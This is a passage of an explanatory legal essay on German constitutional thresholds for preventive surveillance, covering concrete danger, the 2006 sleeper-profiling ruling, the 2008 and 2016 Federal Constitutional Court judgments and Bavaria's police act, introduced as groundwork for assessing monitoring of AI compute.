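# German danger thresholds for preventive surveillance, and what they would allow against risk from AI compute

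## German police law and the constitutional limits on surveillance

Preventive surveillance means collecting information about people, usually in secret, to stop a harm before it happens. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), limits it. The most important limit concerns what the authorities must know before they start.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016), on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA), gives the example of a person who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp abroad. The police do not know whether this person plans an attack or, if so, what kind, where or when. The Court, which makes the final decisions on the meaning of the Basic Law, held that a statute may still allow the police to listen secretly to the person's telephone calls, since the person's own conduct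 may already make some terrorist act probable. A statute may not allow this when the police have only a feeling that watching somebody might reveal something, and most of the difficult law concerns cases between these two.

AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run AI models, raises a harder version of the same question. The feared harm could be very grave, but when monitoring would be most useful, there may be no suspect and no particular event in view. No German court seems to have ruled on such monitoring, so an answer has to be inferred from cases about police, intelligence services and databases.

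### Who collects information, and for what purpose

Each of Germany's sixteen states (Länder) has its own police and its own police act. Bavaria's is the Polizeiaufgabengesetz (PAG). *Ausweitung der Polizeibefugnisse* (Rath 2026) explains that the federal Code of Criminal Procedure applies when the police pursue crimes, and the state's police act applies when they avert future dangers. The same officer may do both in one day, and the legal basis changes with the purpose.

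In criminal cases public prosecutors direct the investigation, and they need facts that point to an offence. How far they may go depends on how serious the offence is. Bugging a home requires suspicion of a particularly serious crime, whereas tracking a car by GPS requires only suspicion of what the legislature calls a considerable one. Measures to avert danger don't require anyone to have committed a crime. They depend instead on the weight of the protected interest (Rechtsgut), such as life or liberty, and on the danger it is in. The two tasks can overlap because German criminal law also punishes some preparations for terrorist violence, so the traveller from the training camp could be both a suspect and a danger.

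The BKA was for a long time a criminal investigation agency, and the states alone were responsible for averting dangers from terrorism. A 2006 constitutional amendment made a federal role possible, and since 1 January 2009 the BKA has also been responsible for averting dangers from international terrorism. The federal legislature gave it nearly the full range of surveillance powers for this work, including informants, microphones in homes, telephone tapping and remote searches of computers. The amendment covered only international terrorism, so a federal police power against a different kind of threat would need its own constitutional basis.

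Intelligence services start investigating earlier than the police, before any actual danger exists. They include the federal and state offices for the protection of the constitution, the Federal Intelligence Service and the Military Counter-Intelligence Service. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* (2013), on a joint counter-terrorism database, gives the fullest account of how they differ from the police. The services collect information covertly and on relatively thin grounds, and the people they watch seldom learn of it and have few ways to go to court. In return, the services have no police powers to act on what they find, and they may not ask the police to take measures that they have no authority to take themselves. Their task is to inform the political leadership about threats that could destabilise the community as a whole.

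The police, by contrast, can search, detain and use force, so they generally work in the open and need specific grounds before they act against an individual. The Court concluded from this that German law does not permit a secret police.

This division would mean little if the police could read the intelligence services' files, because they could then use information gathered under a low threshold while also holding the power to arrest. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore derived from the constitution a principle of separation for data (informationelles Trennungsprinzip), under which police and intelligence services may exchange personal data only in exceptional cases. The database shows how this works in practice. Both kinds of authority had to enter data on people with links to international terrorism. An officer whose search produced a match saw basic identifying details and the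 name of the authority that held the file. To see the rest, which could include bank details, religious affiliation and places visited, the officer had to ask that authority, and the ordinary rules on transfer applied. The officer could open this information directly only in urgent cases. The Court accepted the general design because the database mostly helped officers prepare requests and did not supply information for police operations. It objected to several details, including the rules on storing data about people who had merely been in contact with a suspect.

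Regulators of trades and installations also prevent harm, but their powers differ from those of the police. A large chemical plant needs a permit under the Federal Immission Control Act and a nuclear plant needs one under the Atomic Energy Act, while trade offices supervise businesses under the Trade Regulation Code. These authorities attach conditions to permits, demand documents and inspect premises. They do so openly, and the duties apply to everyone who runs such a business, whether or not they are suspected of anything. The regulators learn mostly about machines, substances and accounts. Asking a plant for its safety records intrudes far less on private life than listening to its manager's telephone calls, so the law can allow it on weaker grounds.

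### The rights at stake

Covert surveillance touches four fundamental rights in particular.

- Informational self-determination is the right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's personal data, which the Court derives from the free development of the personality (Article 2(1)) together with human dignity (Article 1(1)).
- The secrecy of telecommunications (Article 10) protects the content of calls and messages, and also the traffic data that show who was in touch with whom and when.
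- The inviolability of the home (Article 13) protects the private dwelling against entry and against hidden microphones and cameras.
- The confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, which the Court derives from the same two articles as informational self-determination, protects a computer or telephone as a whole against secret intrusion.

The state can interfere with these rights more than once using the same data. In the database case, the authorities had already collected all the data they entered, some of it lawfully under strict conditions. The Court still treated linking the data as a new interference and each later search and access as another, and it required a separate justification for each.

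Companies can hold many of these rights too, because Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of the right permits. A company can invoke the secrecy of its telecommunications, and Article 13 protects its business premises, although ordinary inspections there during working hours have to meet a lower standard than the search of a flat. A company's claim to informational self-determination is weaker than an individual's because it has no human dignity on which to base the right.

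The state can override nearly all of this protection if it has good enough reasons. The exception is what the Court calls the core of private life, such as an intimate conversation between spouses at home. The state may not target this core or use anything it learns from it, however important the purpose. Talk about planning a crime falls outside the core, even between spouses.

### Proportionality, and where the danger threshold belongs

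Any interference with these rights needs a statute, and the statute must be clear enough that citizens can foresee what may happen to them and courts can check what the authorities did. It must also satisfy the principle of proportionality, which German courts apply in four steps:

1. The measure must serve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be suitable, which means that it can help to achieve the aim.
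3. It must be necessary, which means that no milder measure would work equally well.
4. It must be proportionate in the strict sense: the burden on those affected must not be out of proportion to the reasons for imposing it.

In the 2016 case, the Federal Constitutional Court dealt with the first three steps in only a few paragraphs. Protecting people from terrorism is obviously a legitimate aim, secretly gathered information can help, and the judges could see no gentler method that would yield as much. The counter-terrorism database had passed the same steps just as easily in 2013. Very few surveillance laws would fail if the test ended there, because more information is nearly always of some use to the police and an open inquiry can seldom match a secret one.

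The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth step, which balances the severity of the intrusion against the interest that the measure protects. An intrusion is more severe if the measure is secret, reaches into private life, affects many people who gave no cause for it, or lets the state assemble the results into a profile of someone's personality. The Court accepts deep covert surveillance only to protect particularly weighty interests, including life, limb and liberty and the existence or security of the Federation or a state. Because the Basic Law also obliges the state to protect people's lives and freedom against attack by others, a legislature that authorises surveillance is balancing one set of fundamental rights against another.

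A weighty interest is not enough by itself, though. Human life is always at some risk from somebody, so a power to tap telephones "to protect life" could be used against almost anyone. As part of the same balancing, the Court therefore also considers how firmly the facts of the individual case already point to a harm and to this person's part in it. The danger threshold in a statute sets how firmly they must do so. Traditional police law requires a concrete danger (konkrete Gefahr), a situation in a particular case that will probably soon lead to harm if nobody intervenes. For some purposes the legislature may set a lower threshold.

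Because the threshold belongs to the fourth step, it varies with the depth of the intrusion, and the size of the feared harm cannot entirely replace factual grounds. Less intrusive measures can be justified on weaker grounds, and the Court expressly leaves the legislature more freedom with such measures. For deep covert surveillance, the Court does not multiply harm by probability and conclude that a sufficiently terrible outcome justifies watching anyone, however unlikely that outcome is. It gives terrorism great weight but still rules out measures that rest on "relatively vague indications of possible dangers". This is the central obstacle to monitoring for a grave but diffuse risk, so it matters a great deal how deeply a given form of monitoring intrudes.

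### How a statute comes before the constitutional courts

The Federal Constitutional Court acts only on application. Its overview for the public, *Types of proceedings*, lists eight kinds of proceeding, three of which matter for surveillance statutes.

The best known is the constitutional complaint. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?*, any person can lodge one by claiming that an act of public authority, such as a statute, has violated one of their fundamental rights. Someone challenging a statute must normally wait until an authority applies it to them and then go through the ordinary courts first. With secret surveillance, people do not know whether anyone has applied the statute to them, so the Court lets them challenge it directly. In the 2013 case, the complainant could have asked whether the database contained his name, but the answer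 would have covered only that moment. He objected that the authorities could enter him at any time without his knowledge. The complainants in the 2016 case were lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and several present and former members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, who acted as private individuals.

The federal government, a state government or one quarter of the members of the Bundestag can also ask the Court to examine a federal or state statute, a procedure called abstract judicial review. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Abstract judicial review proceedings* explains that applicants need not claim any injury to their own rights, that there is no deadline, and that the Court examines the whole statute, not only the points they raise. The remaining route is through ordinary judges, who may not set aside an act of parliament themselves. A judge who considers a statute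 unconstitutional, and whose case depends on it, must suspend the case and refer the statute to the Court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Specific judicial review proceedings* reports up to 100 such referrals a year.

On 7 July 2026 the Court heard a constitutional complaint and an abstract review of Bavaria's police act together, as shown by the file numbers on the statement of the RAV (2026), a lawyers' association that the Court had invited as an expert.

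Bavaria also has its own constitutional court, the Bavarian Constitutional Court (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof) in Munich. According to its leaflet for applicants, *Merkblatt Verfassungsbeschwerde und Popularklage*, the court reviews Bavarian law against the Bavarian constitution, not the Basic Law, and cannot review federal statutes. Both courts can therefore review a Bavarian police power, each against a different constitution, and the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe may still strike down a statute that the Bavarian court has upheld. Only the Federal Constitutional Court could review the BKA's powers or a federal law on data centres.

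It is unusually easy to bring a case before the Bavarian Constitutional Court in Munich. Article 55 of the *VfGHG*, the act that governs the court, lets anyone bring a popular action (Popularklage) against a provision of Bavarian law. Applicants must explain how the provision unconstitutionally restricts a fundamental right, but they need not be victims of the restriction. They don't need a lawyer, and the proceedings are normally free. The court's *Pressemitteilung zur Tätigkeit des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs im Jahr 2025* (2026) reports a long-run success rate of 9 percent for popular actions. Groups in the state parliament can also bring a dispute over whether a law is constitutional (Meinungsverschiedenheit) if they raised their doubts while parliament was still debating it. The challenge to Bavaria's general police power for "impending danger" combined both procedures, and was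 brought by the Green and Social Democratic groups in the state parliament and 21 people who joined in a popular action, according to the court's *Entscheidungsverkündung zur Generalklausel des Art. 11 a Polizeiaufgabengesetz* (2025).

### Upholding a law on a narrow reading

When the Federal Constitutional Court finds a provision unconstitutional, it can declare the provision void. It can also declare the provision incompatible with the constitution but leave it in force temporarily, to avoid a gap in the law while parliament writes a replacement. In 2016 the Court did this with most of the BKA powers it objected to, leaving them in force until 30 June 2018 at the latest.

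The remaining possibility is interpretation in conformity with the constitution (verfassungskonforme Auslegung). Statutory words often allow a wider and a narrower reading. If only the wider one would violate the constitution, the court can leave the text unchanged and uphold the provision on condition that everyone applies the narrower one. But judges may not give a provision a meaning that its wording and the legislature's evident purpose exclude, because that would be writing a new law.

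Article 11a of the PAG, for example, lets the Bavarian police take "the necessary measures" against an impending danger, and on an ordinary reading those words have hardly any limit. On 13 March 2025, the Bavarian court upheld the article only subject to three conditions, which the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt (2025), the state's law gazette, printed with the ruling. One condition, which is not apparent from the article's text, is that the measures must not intrude deeply on informational self-determination.

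Whether the applicants won or lost such a case depends partly on how the result is described. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof called it a partial success for the popular action and for one of the Green group's two disputes. It rejected the group's other application, and that of the Social Democrats, as inadmissible. *Eine umstrittene Generalklausel vor Gericht* (2025), a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, suggested that the article could equally be called partly unconstitutional. It also argued that the state government now had to amend the text, because reading further limits into an already complicated provision would make police work harder and leave the people affected less certain of their position. The objection has some force. The constitution requires clear statutes so that citizens can see from the law what the police may do to them, and a narrow reading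 restrains the police only if the officer knows both the statute and the judgment.

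## Concrete danger: the traditional threshold for police action

Bavaria's Article 11a applies before a concrete danger exists, so its effect depends on what counts as a concrete danger. State police acts contain a general clause, a catch-all power to take the necessary measures against a concrete danger. Ibler (2013), in *Gefahrenverdacht und polizeiliche Generalklausel*, defines danger under this clause as a situation in which, in the individual case, harm to a protected interest is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future if events run their course. Löffelmann, in *Das neue bayerische Polizeirecht*, describes concrete danger as the undisputed boundary of ordinary police work before Bavaria changed its law. The police could intervene once that threshold was met, but before then they could at most collect information, and only exceptionally, to protect interests of the highest rank.

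### The elements of the definition

*Vorlesung „Polizei- und Ordnungsrecht“ 06* (Durner 2023) illustrates concrete danger with a powerful running dog, from a 2011 Munich case. Such a dog might slip its lead in a park and run towards a playground. The danger would then exist in the individual case because an officer could point to this dog and these children, whereas statistics about large dogs would not be enough.

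Harm must also be close in time, but the "foreseeable future" has no fixed length. The dog may reach the playground in seconds, while a cracked wall above a footpath may stand for weeks, and both can be concrete dangers. Harm that may happen at some indefinite point, after events that nobody can yet predict, does not qualify.

Sufficient probability lies somewhere between a bare possibility and certainty. No statute gives a percentage.

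Kirchhof's *Leitsätze und Schaubilder Nr. 3a* (2011) states that the harm must be more than an insignificant impairment of a protected interest, and Durner excludes mere nuisance. The general clause covers life, health, property, the institutions of the state and the legal order as a whole, so an officer may also intervene to stop somebody from breaking the law. Statutes on deep surveillance list far fewer protected interests.

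Under the general clause, a danger can exist without the last element, attribution to a responsible person, as when a flood threatens. Attribution matters for secret surveillance because the police direct it at people. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) required factual indications of a concrete danger for secret searches of computers in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008). The Court, whose English translations use the term "specific danger", defined that danger by three criteria: the individual case, the nearness of the harm and the connection to particular persons as its cause. Its 2010 ruling, *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form*, applied these criteria to stored telecommunications data.

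This assessment is a forecast and can turn out wrong, so German law judges the officer by what was knowable at the time. Markard, in *PÜ Allgemeines Verwaltungsrecht*, splits the judgment into a diagnosis of the situation, which must rest on reliable indications and general experience, and a prognosis of what an objective observer would expect to follow. Ennuschat, in *Basiswissen Polizei- und Ordnungsrecht*, describes this observer as a well-trained average officer who assesses the situation without hindsight. An officer who stops the dog has therefore acted lawfully even if it turns out to be harmless. Ibler also includes facts that the police did not know but should have known, so an officer who failed to look properly can't rely on ignorance.

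### Who has to answer for a danger

Police law first directs measures at the responsible person (Störer), and there are two ways to become one.

A person can be responsible for a danger through their conduct. Whoever causes a danger must accept the measures needed to end it, even without being at fault. A driver who faints and blocks a railway crossing is as responsible as one who parks there. Since almost every event has many causes, courts usually look for the person whose conduct directly crosses the danger threshold, so the garage that sold the car isn't responsible for where the driver leaves it. Parents can also be responsible for a young child's conduct, and employers for what an employee does in the course of the job.

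A person can also be responsible for a dangerous thing or animal. The police may act against whoever has actual control of it, and normally also against the owner. If a storm loosens the tiles on a roof, the owner must make the roof safe despite having done nothing wrong, because the owner has the power to deal with the danger and benefits from the property. In the park, the friend walking the dog and the owner who stayed at home may both be responsible for it.

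Everyone else is a non-responsible person (Nichtstörer). The police may call on such people only in a near-emergency, typically when the danger is present and serious, neither the police nor the responsible persons can deal with it in time, and helping would not put the helper in serious danger. For example, the police might requisition a neighbour's ladder to rescue someone from a burning flat, and the neighbour can claim compensation.

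These rules are hard to apply when the police are collecting information. If they don't yet know who is planning an attack, they cannot tell who is responsible from who is uninvolved, and searching a large set of records will mostly affect people who have nothing to do with the attack.

### Abstract, suspected, apparent and present danger

An abstract danger exists when an analysis of typical cases, which may all be imaginary, shows that a type of situation is sufficiently likely to cause harm, according to a teaching paper from FHVR AuB, a Bavarian public-service college. Large dogs running loose on playgrounds are an example. An abstract danger is enough for a police ordinance, as Kirchhof notes, so a town may require leads on all its playgrounds before any particular dog poses a danger. It does not justify an order against an individual. But once the ordinance is in force, letting a dog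 run loose on a playground breaks the law, so an officer may intervene.

With a suspected danger (Gefahrenverdacht), the officer sees some signs of danger but knows that important facts are missing. For example, a suitcase left alone on a station platform may contain clothes or explosives. Ibler argues that the general clause does not cover this situation, so the police need a special provision. Such provisions exist, for example in soil protection law, which lets the authorities order an investigation of land they suspect is contaminated. Other scholars allow provisional steps under the general clause, such as clearing the platform while an expert examines the case. They consider even a modest probability enough when a bomb could kill dozens of people.

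An apparent danger (Anscheinsgefahr) is one that looks real to a careful officer but turns out not to be. If a man waves a realistic toy pistol in a bank, the law treats this as a danger, so an officer who disarms him acts lawfully. If an officer mistakes an umbrella for a pistol when any colleague would have seen an umbrella, the officer has only imagined a danger and acts unlawfully.

A present danger (gegenwärtige Gefahr) is the most demanding of these categories. The harm must have already begun, or be almost certain to begin immediately or in the very near future. For example, the danger is present when the dog has knocked a child down and is biting. According to Ennuschat, the powers that require a present danger in North Rhine-Westphalia include measures against uninvolved people and ordering a person out of a home.

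### The sliding scale and its limit

The greater the expected harm, the lower the probability required for police action. Ennuschat calls this the principle of inverse proportionality. Löffelmann traces the same idea through about twenty years of the Federal Constitutional Court's rulings. He quotes a version in which graver harm lowers both the required probability and the required strength of the facts that point to the harm.

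An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. A loose shop sign has a 60 percent chance of falling within a week and breaking a passer-by's wrist. A gas tank with a failed pressure valve has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exploding that week and killing 1,000 people. If one death counts as much as 1,000 broken wrists, the expected harm is 0.6 broken wrists from the sign and 0.2 deaths, or 200 broken wrists, from the tank. The explosion is 3,000 times less likely than the sign falling, but its expected harm is more than 300 times as great.

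German courts ask whether the known facts make harm probable enough to justify the particular measure, and Ibler treats the answer as an evaluative judgment. The courts do not calculate expected harm in this way, with an exchange rate for deaths and a percentage for attacks. The calculation also sets no minimum probability. If the chance of the explosion fell to one in a million, the expected harm would be one broken wrist, still more than the expected harm from the sign. An event that could kill a million people would have the same expected harm at a probability of one in a billion.

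The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) limits the sliding scale. The Court accepts the scale but also weighs the intrusion, so a lower probability is more acceptable when the threatened harm is greater and the burden on those affected is smaller. It also considers the measure's chances of success. But even for exceptionally weighty interests, "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with", and any serious intrusion must rest on specific facts.

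In the example, the failed valve is such a fact. It justifies ordering the operator to empty the tank and clearing the street until that is done. If 1 in 5,000 were only the average for all gas tanks in the country, the state could respond with general safety rules, but the police could not use the average as evidence of a concrete danger at a particular address, because it would not be specific to that tank.

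### The search for sleepers after 11 September 2001

The Court stated this limit in a case about electronic profiling (Rasterfahndung). In this method, the police obtain personal records from other authorities or private bodies and compare them by computer to find people who share certain characteristics. The BKA developed it against left-wing terrorism in the 1970s and credits it with finding a Red Army Faction hideout in Frankfurt, where the police arrested a member of the group. The BKA reported that terrorists adapted to the method after it became known.

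Some of the attackers of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany. Within a week, the state interior ministries set up a coordination group under the BKA to look for other "sleepers", people prepared to commit terrorist acts who live lawfully and attract as little attention as possible until they act. The group agreed on a profile: male, aged 18 to 40, a current or former student, Muslim, and born in, or a national of, a listed country with a mostly Muslim population.

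On 2 October 2001 the Düsseldorf Local Court approved a request by the city's police to begin the search in North Rhine-Westphalia. It ordered every residents' registration office and university in the state, as well as the national register of foreigners, to hand over records of men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The BVerfG's *Beschluss vom 4. April 2006* (2006), the full German text of the decision under the Court's German initials, sets out what happened to them:

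| Stage in North Rhine-Westphalia | Number |
|---|---:|
| Records that the authorities and universities supplied | 5,233,721 |
| Records that first matched the profile | 11,004 |
| Records in the BKA's national file in January 2003 | 9,982 |
| People whom officers also identified in a comparison file | 816 |
| Cases that officers examined more closely | 72 |
| People against whom the police took further measures | 8 |
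| Criminal proceedings that followed from those measures | 0 |

A computer sorted the records first, and by 10 December 2001 the police had deleted the more than 5.2 million that did not match. A courier took the rest to the BKA, including 1,185 that should have been deleted, among them records of women and of Christians. The BKA combined the 31,988 records from all the states in a file called "Schläfer" (sleepers). It compared this file with others that covered an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people, such as holders of pilot's licences and people who needed security clearance for nuclear sites. The computer reported a possible match when two items agreed, for instance name and date of birth. Officers in Düsseldorf then checked on screen whether the two records belonged to the same person. If they did, the BKA added a note to the file, for example that the student could fly a plane.

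As far as the Court could tell, the search did not expose a single sleeper anywhere in Germany, and no charges resulted. The BKA told the Court that it had never expected to find many terrorists, but that the chance of finding a few justified the effort. It also reported useful leads, several investigations in the states that drew on the results, and cases that the police had passed to the intelligence services. The Court pointed out that the BKA's statement did not mention any unmasked terrorist. There may have been very few sleepers to find, so the failure doesn't prove that profiling can never work, but it does show that such a search affects many uninvolved people when the profile describes ordinary lives.

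### Why a general threat was not enough

A Moroccan Muslim student at the University of Duisburg, born in 1978, challenged the order. The statute then in force in North Rhine-Westphalia allowed profiling only against a present danger to the existence or security of the Federation or a state, or to life, limb or liberty. Three courts in Düsseldorf found such a danger. The Local Court conceded that nobody could predict an imminent attack, but it expected retaliation for American military action at any time and said the required probability fell as the possible harm rose. The Higher Regional Court went furthest, holding that even a remote possibility was enough when the possible harm was particularly great, although it knew of no concrete signs of attacks in Germany. It accepted that the student was not a responsible person but found he had a connection to the danger, "albeit weak", because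 the police had listed his nationality as suspicious.

This applied the sliding scale without a lower limit. Other courts, in Frankfurt, Wiesbaden and Berlin, had already resisted that approach. They applied the traditional meaning of present danger to the same nationwide search and found that no such danger existed.

On 4 April 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the decisions of the two higher Düsseldorf courts and sent the case back, but it did not strike down the statute. The court held that the legislature had to require at least a concrete danger, and that the lower courts had wrongly interpreted the statute as not requiring one. The legislature did not have to require a present danger, because profiling takes so long that it would usually come too late. By then most state legislatures had dropped the danger requirement from their profiling provisions, so the reasoning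 affected many laws besides the one under review.

The judges required this minimum because they considered the intrusion severe. Each piece of data was fairly harmless on its own, but the statute let the police collect nearly any data from nearly any public or private body, including information on religion, and link it all together. The people the computer selected were more likely to be investigated further. A search aimed at foreigners of one faith could also strengthen prejudice against everyone in that group. Above all, none of the people affected had given the police a reason to look at them. Under the profile, an inconspicuous life counted as grounds for suspicion, so lawful behaviour offered no protection.

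The facts were too weak to justify such a serious intrusion. The American strikes in Afghanistan and the Afghan ambassador's threats of retaliation made attacks conceivable, but they were not evidence of preparations in Germany. The police had also listed possible targets and named 42 people in the state as supporters or contacts of Osama bin Laden's network, but had said little about these people. The BVerfG held that this information merely underlined the general possibility of an attack. Such a general threat had existed almost without interruption for more than four years, and international tensions that terrorists might exploit keep recurring. If these were enough, the police could use profiling at practically any time. The statute also limited requests to data "needed for the individual case", and without a concrete danger there would be no individual case for deciding which data the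 police needed.

A danger can last a long time and still be concrete. The Court calls this a permanent danger (Dauergefahr), meaning that harm is sufficiently probable at any point over a longer period. Sleepers could create such a danger, but the police would need facts indicating that somebody was preparing an attack, or that people in Germany were standing by for attacks there or abroad in the foreseeable future. The police would not need to know who these people were, and profiling could then help to find them.

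### The objection from hidden plots

A competent conspirator leaves no such facts, so if the police may search only after they have evidence of a plot, they will miss careful terrorists, who may well be more dangerous than the careless ones they find. Justice Haas raised a related concern in her dissent. If the constitution itself demands a concrete danger, not even the legislature can let the police investigate earlier. The Court had decided by six votes to two that the Düsseldorf rulings were unconstitutional, and she thought it had left the state "weitgehend wehrlos", largely defenceless, in an important field.

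Much of her argument is that the intrusion was less serious than the majority held. The people in the files had already given most of this information to public authorities, and a neighbour could have discovered much of it by asking around. She also denied that the number of people affected made the intrusion worse, because each person experiences only the intrusion into their own rights, and no individual stands out among millions of records until the list has shrunk to a few dozen names. She thought the majority was inconsistent in counting both the secrecy of the search and its intimidating effect as aggravating factors. In her view, terrorism intimidates people far more and may keep them away from restaurants, crowds and trains, so the state protects their freedom when it reduces that fear.

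She also argued that the majority had misunderstood what profiling is for. The police use it when they do not know who the perpetrators are, so they cannot be expected to show beforehand that the people in the records are connected to the danger. The search had taken 20 months, which is too long for a present danger and probably for a concrete one too. She would have kept the statute's wording but required a lower probability when the possible harm was greater, as the Düsseldorf judges had done. She also wanted legislatures to be free to allow less intrusive investigations before a concrete danger arises, provided there was a well-founded reason for them. She thought the threat in 2001 was reason enough, because two of the attackers had lived in North Rhine-Westphalia and the later bombings in Madrid and London confirmed that Europe was a target.

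The majority replied that the state must fight terrorism, but only by means that the rule of law permits. It added that absolute security is unattainable, and that even trying to achieve it would sacrifice freedom. A government may not use its constitutional duty to protect life to make the ban on disproportionate intrusions meaningless. Otherwise any measure would be lawful if it was useful and no milder one would work. A legislature may adjust the balance between freedom and security in response to new threats, but may not fundamentally change it.

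This does not refute the objection about careful conspirators. The category of permanent danger solves part of the timing problem, because a search that takes 20 months can still be useful while the danger lasts. But the police first need facts to establish that danger, so they cannot use profiling against a plot that leaves no trace. The majority accepted this limit as a consequence of the constitution. It left earlier reconnaissance possible in other forms, for instance where facts already connect a particular person with a threat. The court later developed its lower threshold from that situation in its 2016 judgment.

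The two sides were closer on principle than the word "defenceless" suggests. Both let the required probability depend partly on how deeply a measure intrudes, and Haas could accept a remote possibility largely because she thought the intrusion slight. The majority indicated that a legislature might compensate for the missing link between the people searched and the danger, either by designing the measure so that it placed no appreciable burden on those affected or by confining the power to narrow circumstances. North Rhine-Westphalia's legislature had done neither, so the power had to be limited by requiring a concrete danger.

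## The 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office Act

The Federal Constitutional Court first set out a threshold below concrete danger in 2008, in a case about secret searches of computers. In 2016 it restated the rule for highly intrusive covert surveillance in general and added a version for terrorist crimes.

### The computer-search decision of 2008

In December 2006 an Act in North Rhine-Westphalia allowed the state's intelligence service, the office for the protection of the constitution, to break into computers secretly. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, no other German authority had an explicit power to do this. Officers could exploit a security flaw or install spyware, then read stored files, watch the owner use the computer and control it remotely. The Act required little more than factual indications that the method would produce information about anti-constitutional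 activities. The complainants included a journalist who visited extremist websites for her work, a member of the party Die Linke, and a lawyer who represented a leading member of the Kurdish organisation PKK.

The Court declared the power void. In the same decision, it recognised for the first time a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, because the older rights left gaps. The secrecy of telecommunications protects a message in transit, but not once it is stored on the recipient's hard disk. The inviolability of the home depends on place, while spyware can reach a laptop anywhere. Informational self-determination mainly deals with separate acts of data collection, whereas a single intrusion into a computer can yield letters, photographs, passwords and diary-like notes.

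The Federal Constitutional Court required that such searches respond to a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as life, liberty or the working of vital infrastructure. But it allowed officers to start before they can show that harm is sufficiently likely in the near future, provided that specific facts already point to a danger in the individual case. Those facts must show what type of event may happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable period. They must also indicate that particular people will be involved, and the officers must know enough about these people to aim the search at them and largely confine it to them.

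The police still needed a rough time frame and a link to individual people, but they no longer had to show that harm was likely within that time frame. North Rhine-Westphalia's Act failed even this lower standard because it contained no adequate danger threshold and did not ensure that a judge or an equally independent body checked each search in advance.

### The powers of 2009

Later in 2008 the federal legislature passed the BKA's counter-terrorism powers. It borrowed the Court's wording for computer searches but drafted the thresholds for other measures less carefully. § 20k of the BKA Act allowed a computer search before a concrete danger existed only if specific facts pointed to a danger that particular persons posed in the individual case. § 20g, which covered long-term observation, tracking devices, hidden recording outside homes, informants and undercover officers, required only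 facts that justified the assumption that a person would commit a terrorist offence. § 20l allowed the BKA to tap a person's telephone if specific facts justified the assumption that this person was preparing such an offence, and § 20m set the same condition for traffic data.

*Polizeiliche Gefahrenabwehr mit heimlichen Überwachungsmaßnahmen* (Graulich 2016), a case note by a former federal administrative judge, points out that no federal police force had ever had such a full set of powers. The states had developed these powers in their own police acts over four decades. The Court had mostly dealt with modern police law through individual cases from the states, so a ruling on the BKA Act was bound to affect state law too.

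The Act allowed the BKA to step in only if a danger crossed state borders, no state police force was clearly responsible, or a state asked it to take over. The threatened offences had to be on a list of grave crimes in the Criminal Code, be capable of seriously damaging a state or an international organisation, and have a terrorist aim, such as intimidating the population or destroying a state's basic political structures.

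Lawyers, journalists, politicians and others brought the two constitutional complaints. They challenged the thresholds, the rules for protecting intimate conversations and professional secrets, and the rules for passing data to other authorities at home and abroad. The Court heard the case on 7 July 2015 and gave judgment on 20 April 2016.

### How the Court built the threshold

The central passage is paragraphs 104 to 113 of the judgment. It begins with the requirements for all deep covert surveillance: a weighty interest, reliable facts that point to a threat to that interest, and a link to the person under surveillance. A reasonable outsider looking at the objective circumstances must conclude that this person is involved (*verfangen*, "caught up" or "entangled").

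The Federal Constitutional Court then considered how specific the danger must be, which depends on the burden the measure imposes. For hidden microphones and cameras in homes, the Basic Law itself requires an acute danger (dringende Gefahr), meaning both serious harm and a high probability of it. For the other measures, a concrete danger is always enough, and the Court had to decide whether a legislature could set a lower threshold.

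The Court held that a legislature that wants to prevent crimes may relax the requirement that the police foresee how events will lead to harm. But the legislature must still require a *hinreichend konkretisierte Gefahr*, a sufficiently identifiable danger. A *konkrete* danger already exists in the particular case, while a *konkretisierte* danger is only definite enough for the police to recognise. There must at least be factual indications that a concrete danger may develop. General experience is not enough by itself, so the police need specific facts about the case that support a forecast of harm and connect it to somebody.

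There are two ways to meet this standard. The event route, which comes from the 2008 decision, starts from something that may happen. The conduct route starts from a person and applies only to terrorist crimes.

| | Concrete danger | Identifiable danger: event route | Identifiable danger: conduct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may happen | Harm to a protected interest in a particular case | An event that the police can specify at least by type | Some terrorist crime, possibly of unknown type |
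| When | In the foreseeable future | Within a foreseeable period | In the foreseeable future, though the police may have no time frame for a particular attack |
| How likely | Sufficiently probable | Not yet sufficiently probable, but specific facts point to it | Specifically probable, because of the person's own conduct |
| Who | For covert surveillance, a person involved in the danger | People whom the police know well enough to target | The person whose conduct supports the forecast |

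The Court explained the conduct route by noting that terrorists often plan for a long time, and that an attacker may be an individual with no criminal record who strikes at an unpredictable place and in an unpredictable way. Under the event route, the police would have to wait until they knew what kind of attack was coming. The full German text (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016) cites the 2008 decision and a later one for the event route but no earlier ruling for the conduct route.

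The two routes relax the requirements for a concrete danger in different ways. On the event route, the police can act on a weaker forecast because they know what type of event to expect and roughly when. On the conduct route they may know neither, so the forecast about the person has to be stronger. The Court requires a "konkrete Wahrscheinlichkeit", a specific probability, that this person will commit a terrorist crime, which may not be much lower than the probability needed for a concrete danger. The main concession is that the police don't have to say what the crime will be.

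### Cases on either side of the line

Suppose two men use false names to buy chemicals from which they could make explosives. The seller notes the number plate of their van, and an informant hears them discussing a street festival in six weeks' time. The police can't tell whether the men know how to build a bomb or whether they mean to attack anyone. But they know what type of event to fear and roughly when it might happen, and they can direct surveillance at the two men without knowing their real names. The police can therefore use the event route, even if a bombing is not yet probable enough to count as a concrete danger.

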